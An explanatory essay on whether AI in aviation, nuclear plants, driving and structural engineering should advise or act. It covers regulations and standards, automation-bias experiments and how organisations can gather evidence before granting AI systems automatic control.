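A cockpit collision-avoidance system's warning to climb or descend is formally an advisory, but airlines train pilots to obey it at once, and the system's design assumes they will respond to the first warning within about five seconds. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. One crew obeyed its system's instruction to descend. The other crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, even though its system's instruction was to climb. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

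The FAA roadmap cites ACAS X, the newest collision-avoidance standard, as an example of machine learning in aviation because machine learning helped produce its risk models. ACAS X suits its role because its task is narrow and engineers can test it on enormous numbers of simulated encounters before pilots rely on it. A general AI assistant that offers a new plan in the last five seconds of an emergency would have neither advantage. It could be useful earlier, for example by helping engineers find emergencies that the procedures don't cover.

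### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Much of the binding law that applies to AI in aircraft predates the technology. US aviation regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, and the FAA applies them whether or not the equipment uses AI. In its AI roadmap, which is a plan and not a regulation, the FAA advises starting with lower-risk uses and expanding as experience grows.

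The roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after approval, from learning AI, which changes during operation. According to a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, developers of learned AI must consider the full range of conditions the system will meet over its life. If conditions later fall outside that range, the FAA intends to handle the problem through its existing programme for the continued safety of aircraft.

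The European Union's AI Act is binding and took effect in stages from August 2024. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and it specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These requirements apply to aviation through the EU's aviation rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025, but the proposal is not binding.

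EASA's guidance is also non-binding, though it goes further than most on rare conditions. EASA defines an edge case as a situation that occurs rarely within the intended operating conditions, and asks developers to test robustness in such cases. It separately defines a novelty as a situation that appears to fall within those conditions only because nobody listed the feature that makes it different. A temporary lane closure would be a novelty for a driving system whose designers had specified the weather, speed and type of road but not whether a lane was open.

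In the second issue of its guidance, from 2024, EASA said it would at first accept no learned components in the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A system that only gives advice isn't automatically exempt, because the limit depends on the consequences of a failure as well as on who decides. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June that extends the guidance to Level 3 AI, where the human user may be remote or absent.

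In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether tests cover abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them in those conditions. It also said that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output without that check.

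In 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published a set of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators ask developers to manage AI according to how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. A program that searches maintenance records would therefore need less scrutiny than one that controls cooling water. The principles don't replace each country's binding licensing rules.

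International standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, separates AI inside a safety system from AI that engineers use to develop one, and divides each group by whether the AI can make decisions automatically. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for Class I. For Class II, developers need additional methods to cover the gaps in those standards, and for Class III nobody has yet identified adequate methods. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. The National Academies describe a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements and ways to verify them across several industries.

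ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, deals with rare conditions mainly through testing. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, it calls for checks on the component, the complete system and its operation, and makes simulation of driving conditions, including dangerous or rare ones, an essential part of the evidence.

In structural engineering, the main safeguard is the engineer's personal responsibility. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 stating that AI cannot be accountable or replace a professional engineer's judgement. The policy has no legal force, but state licensing laws generally allow engineers to seal only work they did or directly supervised. Under these laws, the engineer who seals an AI-assisted design is responsible for it, but the laws don't specify how to find rare errors in it.

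### What the National Academies propose

In 2025, the National Academies committee published findings and ten research gaps, but no numbered recommendations. The most important change it wants is for manufacturers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe enough before broad use, with regulators relying less on investigating accidents afterwards. It suggests that review boards, like those that approve experiments on people, examine a deployment plan in advance and again as the plan changes.

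The committee also wants developers to report crashes and near misses caused by a system's misreading of its surroundings to an independent, publicly funded body for each field. That body would analyse the causes and publish safety results, and regulators would enforce upgrades to systems already in use. Experts would regularly change and randomise the official tests to include recent failures, so that developers could not design a system merely to pass a known list. The committee compares one such test to a driving test and wants physical test sites and accurate simulators to support it.

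The ten research gaps include the need for better ways to specify training data, detect shortcuts and express uncertainty. They also include the need for methods to evaluate a complete system in its working environment, a topic on which the National Academies found little research. The committee judged language models not yet ready for safety-critical applications, based on the technology at the end of 2024.

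These proposals would provide much of the evidence that engineers lack about rare events. But building a new reporting body in every field would be expensive and slow, and it would be difficult to make companies report events that only they have recorded.

### The case for letting AI decide

Keeping a person in charge can also lead to deaths. If an AI system makes fewer serious mistakes than people, each year it is limited to giving advice may allow accidents that it would have prevented by acting automatically. Waymo's cars, for example, operate without a human driver and have a better injury record on surface streets than the average human driver. Requiring a person to approve each movement would be too slow and might make the cars less safe.

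In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. If the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg, the observer should predict that he will stay at home.

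The broken leg example supports a human veto because a broken leg is a rare event that the formula's data do not contain. But *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported that experts who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. An engineer reviews them all, corrects six of the ten mistakes, and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 990 good decisions. The review leaves about 54 errors instead of ten. The engineer's veto may still be worthwhile if the errors differ greatly in severity. If each wrong rejection only delays some work, while each of the six corrected mistakes would have injured someone, preventing the six injuries matters more than avoiding 50 delays. In an emergency, though, rejecting a good action can be fatal, as the collision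 over Überlingen showed.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them where the AI was better. An organisation therefore has to know whether people or the AI are better at a task, and this may differ between ordinary and unusual cases.

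Supporters of AI can also argue that broad models need fewer examples of each danger because they can reason from general knowledge. The driving tests described earlier partly support this, since broadly trained models handle unfamiliar objects better than models trained only on driving data, though they still often fail. In a cautionary example from the National Academies, a narrowly trained controller flew a racing drone half a second faster than the Swiss champion, but human champions easily beat it after a small change to the track.

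### Cummings on judgement under uncertainty

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, made a well-known argument for keeping people in charge of unusual cases. Her paper *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) builds on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is nearly automatic, such as holding a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, such as stopping at a red light. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do when no rule fits. Cummings adds expertise to these, which people use when the situation is most uncertain.

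Cummings argues that automation suits skill-based tasks and many rule-based ones, while people have the advantage as uncertainty grows. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she applies this to learned systems and argues that estimating probabilities is not the same as exercising judgement under uncertainty. A driving model can calculate a police car's most likely movement from past traffic, but an experienced driver who has never seen the manoeuvre may still infer that the officer is holding everyone back for a reason.

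One objection is that ordinary traffic is full of uncertainty, and Waymo's cars handle most of it well. Their low injury rate would be hard to explain if learned systems could manage only simple skills and fixed rules. Broad models also make the boundary between rules and reasoning less clear than it was in 2014. But the repeated entries into construction closures fit a narrower version of her argument, that AI can handle common kinds of uncertainty but may fail when the meaning of a situation changes.

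Another objection is that operators' intuition may be unreliable in rare emergencies. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that expert intuition is reliable only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Rare emergencies often provide neither. An operator with 20 years' experience may never have seen the fault before. The case for human control is therefore strongest when people have time to investigate and can use their knowledge of how the plant works, and weaker when they must rely on intuition.

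### What wrong advice does to experts

Using AI for advice is safe only if people can reject bad advice, and in experiments they often fail to. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
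|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the accuracy lost because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. But the wrong suggestions were also fairly common, and a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 cases gives its users much less practice in doubting it.

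An automated aid can also mislead people by failing to warn them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that pointed out most events but missed a few. Those students responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it missed, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. Students are not trained pilots, but the finding matters for rare hazards because an AI checker is most likely to fail by raising no alarm.

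Engineers who rely on AI advice for a long time may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes could explain some of the fall.

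In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs for reducing over-reliance on AI with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the design, people had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the poorest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an engineering firm might find its staff trying to avoid them.

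Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a mistake easy to see. The tool should therefore show the load, span and formula for the steel beam, so that an engineer can check them. A fluent paragraph on why the beam is suitable may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

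None of these experiments tested structural engineers or plant operators. An organisation that relies on their review should run its own trial, planting errors in the AI's output, including unusual ones, and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The trial should also remove some warnings, because wrong suggestions alone would not test whether reviewers notice what the AI leaves out.

### Evidence for moving from advice to action

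A period of advisory use can supply much of the evidence that engineers need before letting a system act. Engineers should record their own decision before they see the AI's, because otherwise their agreement may only show that they followed the AI. The organisation can then compare the results of the engineers alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It should count errors by severity, because a system that prevents 50 delays but causes one explosion is not an improvement.

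The organisation also has to count each kind of case separately. Suppose the AI makes 3,000 maintenance decisions without a serious error. By the rule of three, its serious-error rate is probably below 0.1 percent. But if only 30 of those decisions concerned unusual equipment, the upper bound on the error rate for that equipment is about 10 percent. This evidence could justify letting the AI decide about common equipment and leaving decisions about unusual equipment to engineers, provided that the system can reliably tell the two apart.

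Equipment lists can make that separation easy in a plant, where each pump has a known type and history. It is much harder on a road, where a car has to recognise an unusual situation from its sensors. Pappas told Frueh that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to reach the required level of safety, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. Moving to automatic action within a narrow, well-tested domain follows the safety engineers' approach.

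Tests inside that domain should go beyond expected conditions. The National Academies distinguish reliability, which is good performance in expected conditions, from robustness to moderate changes and resilience to unforeseen ones. Researchers have concentrated on reliability and largely neglected resilience. For a system that controls a pump, engineers could test robustness by adding noise to the sensors, and resilience by disconnecting a sensor without warning. The system should stop the pump safely or return control early enough for an operator to act.

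An independent safety layer strengthens the case for automatic action if engineers have tested the layer on the AI's own mistakes. A pressure valve that opens reliably protects well against a wrong pressure setting, but not against a decision to skip an inspection. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds great potential in automatic flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them.

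The organisation must also decide in advance what would return the system to advisory use, such as one serious near miss, a rise in unfamiliar inputs, or a software update. After an update, engineers can run the new version alongside the old one and compare the two versions' decisions, especially on past near misses, before letting the new version act.
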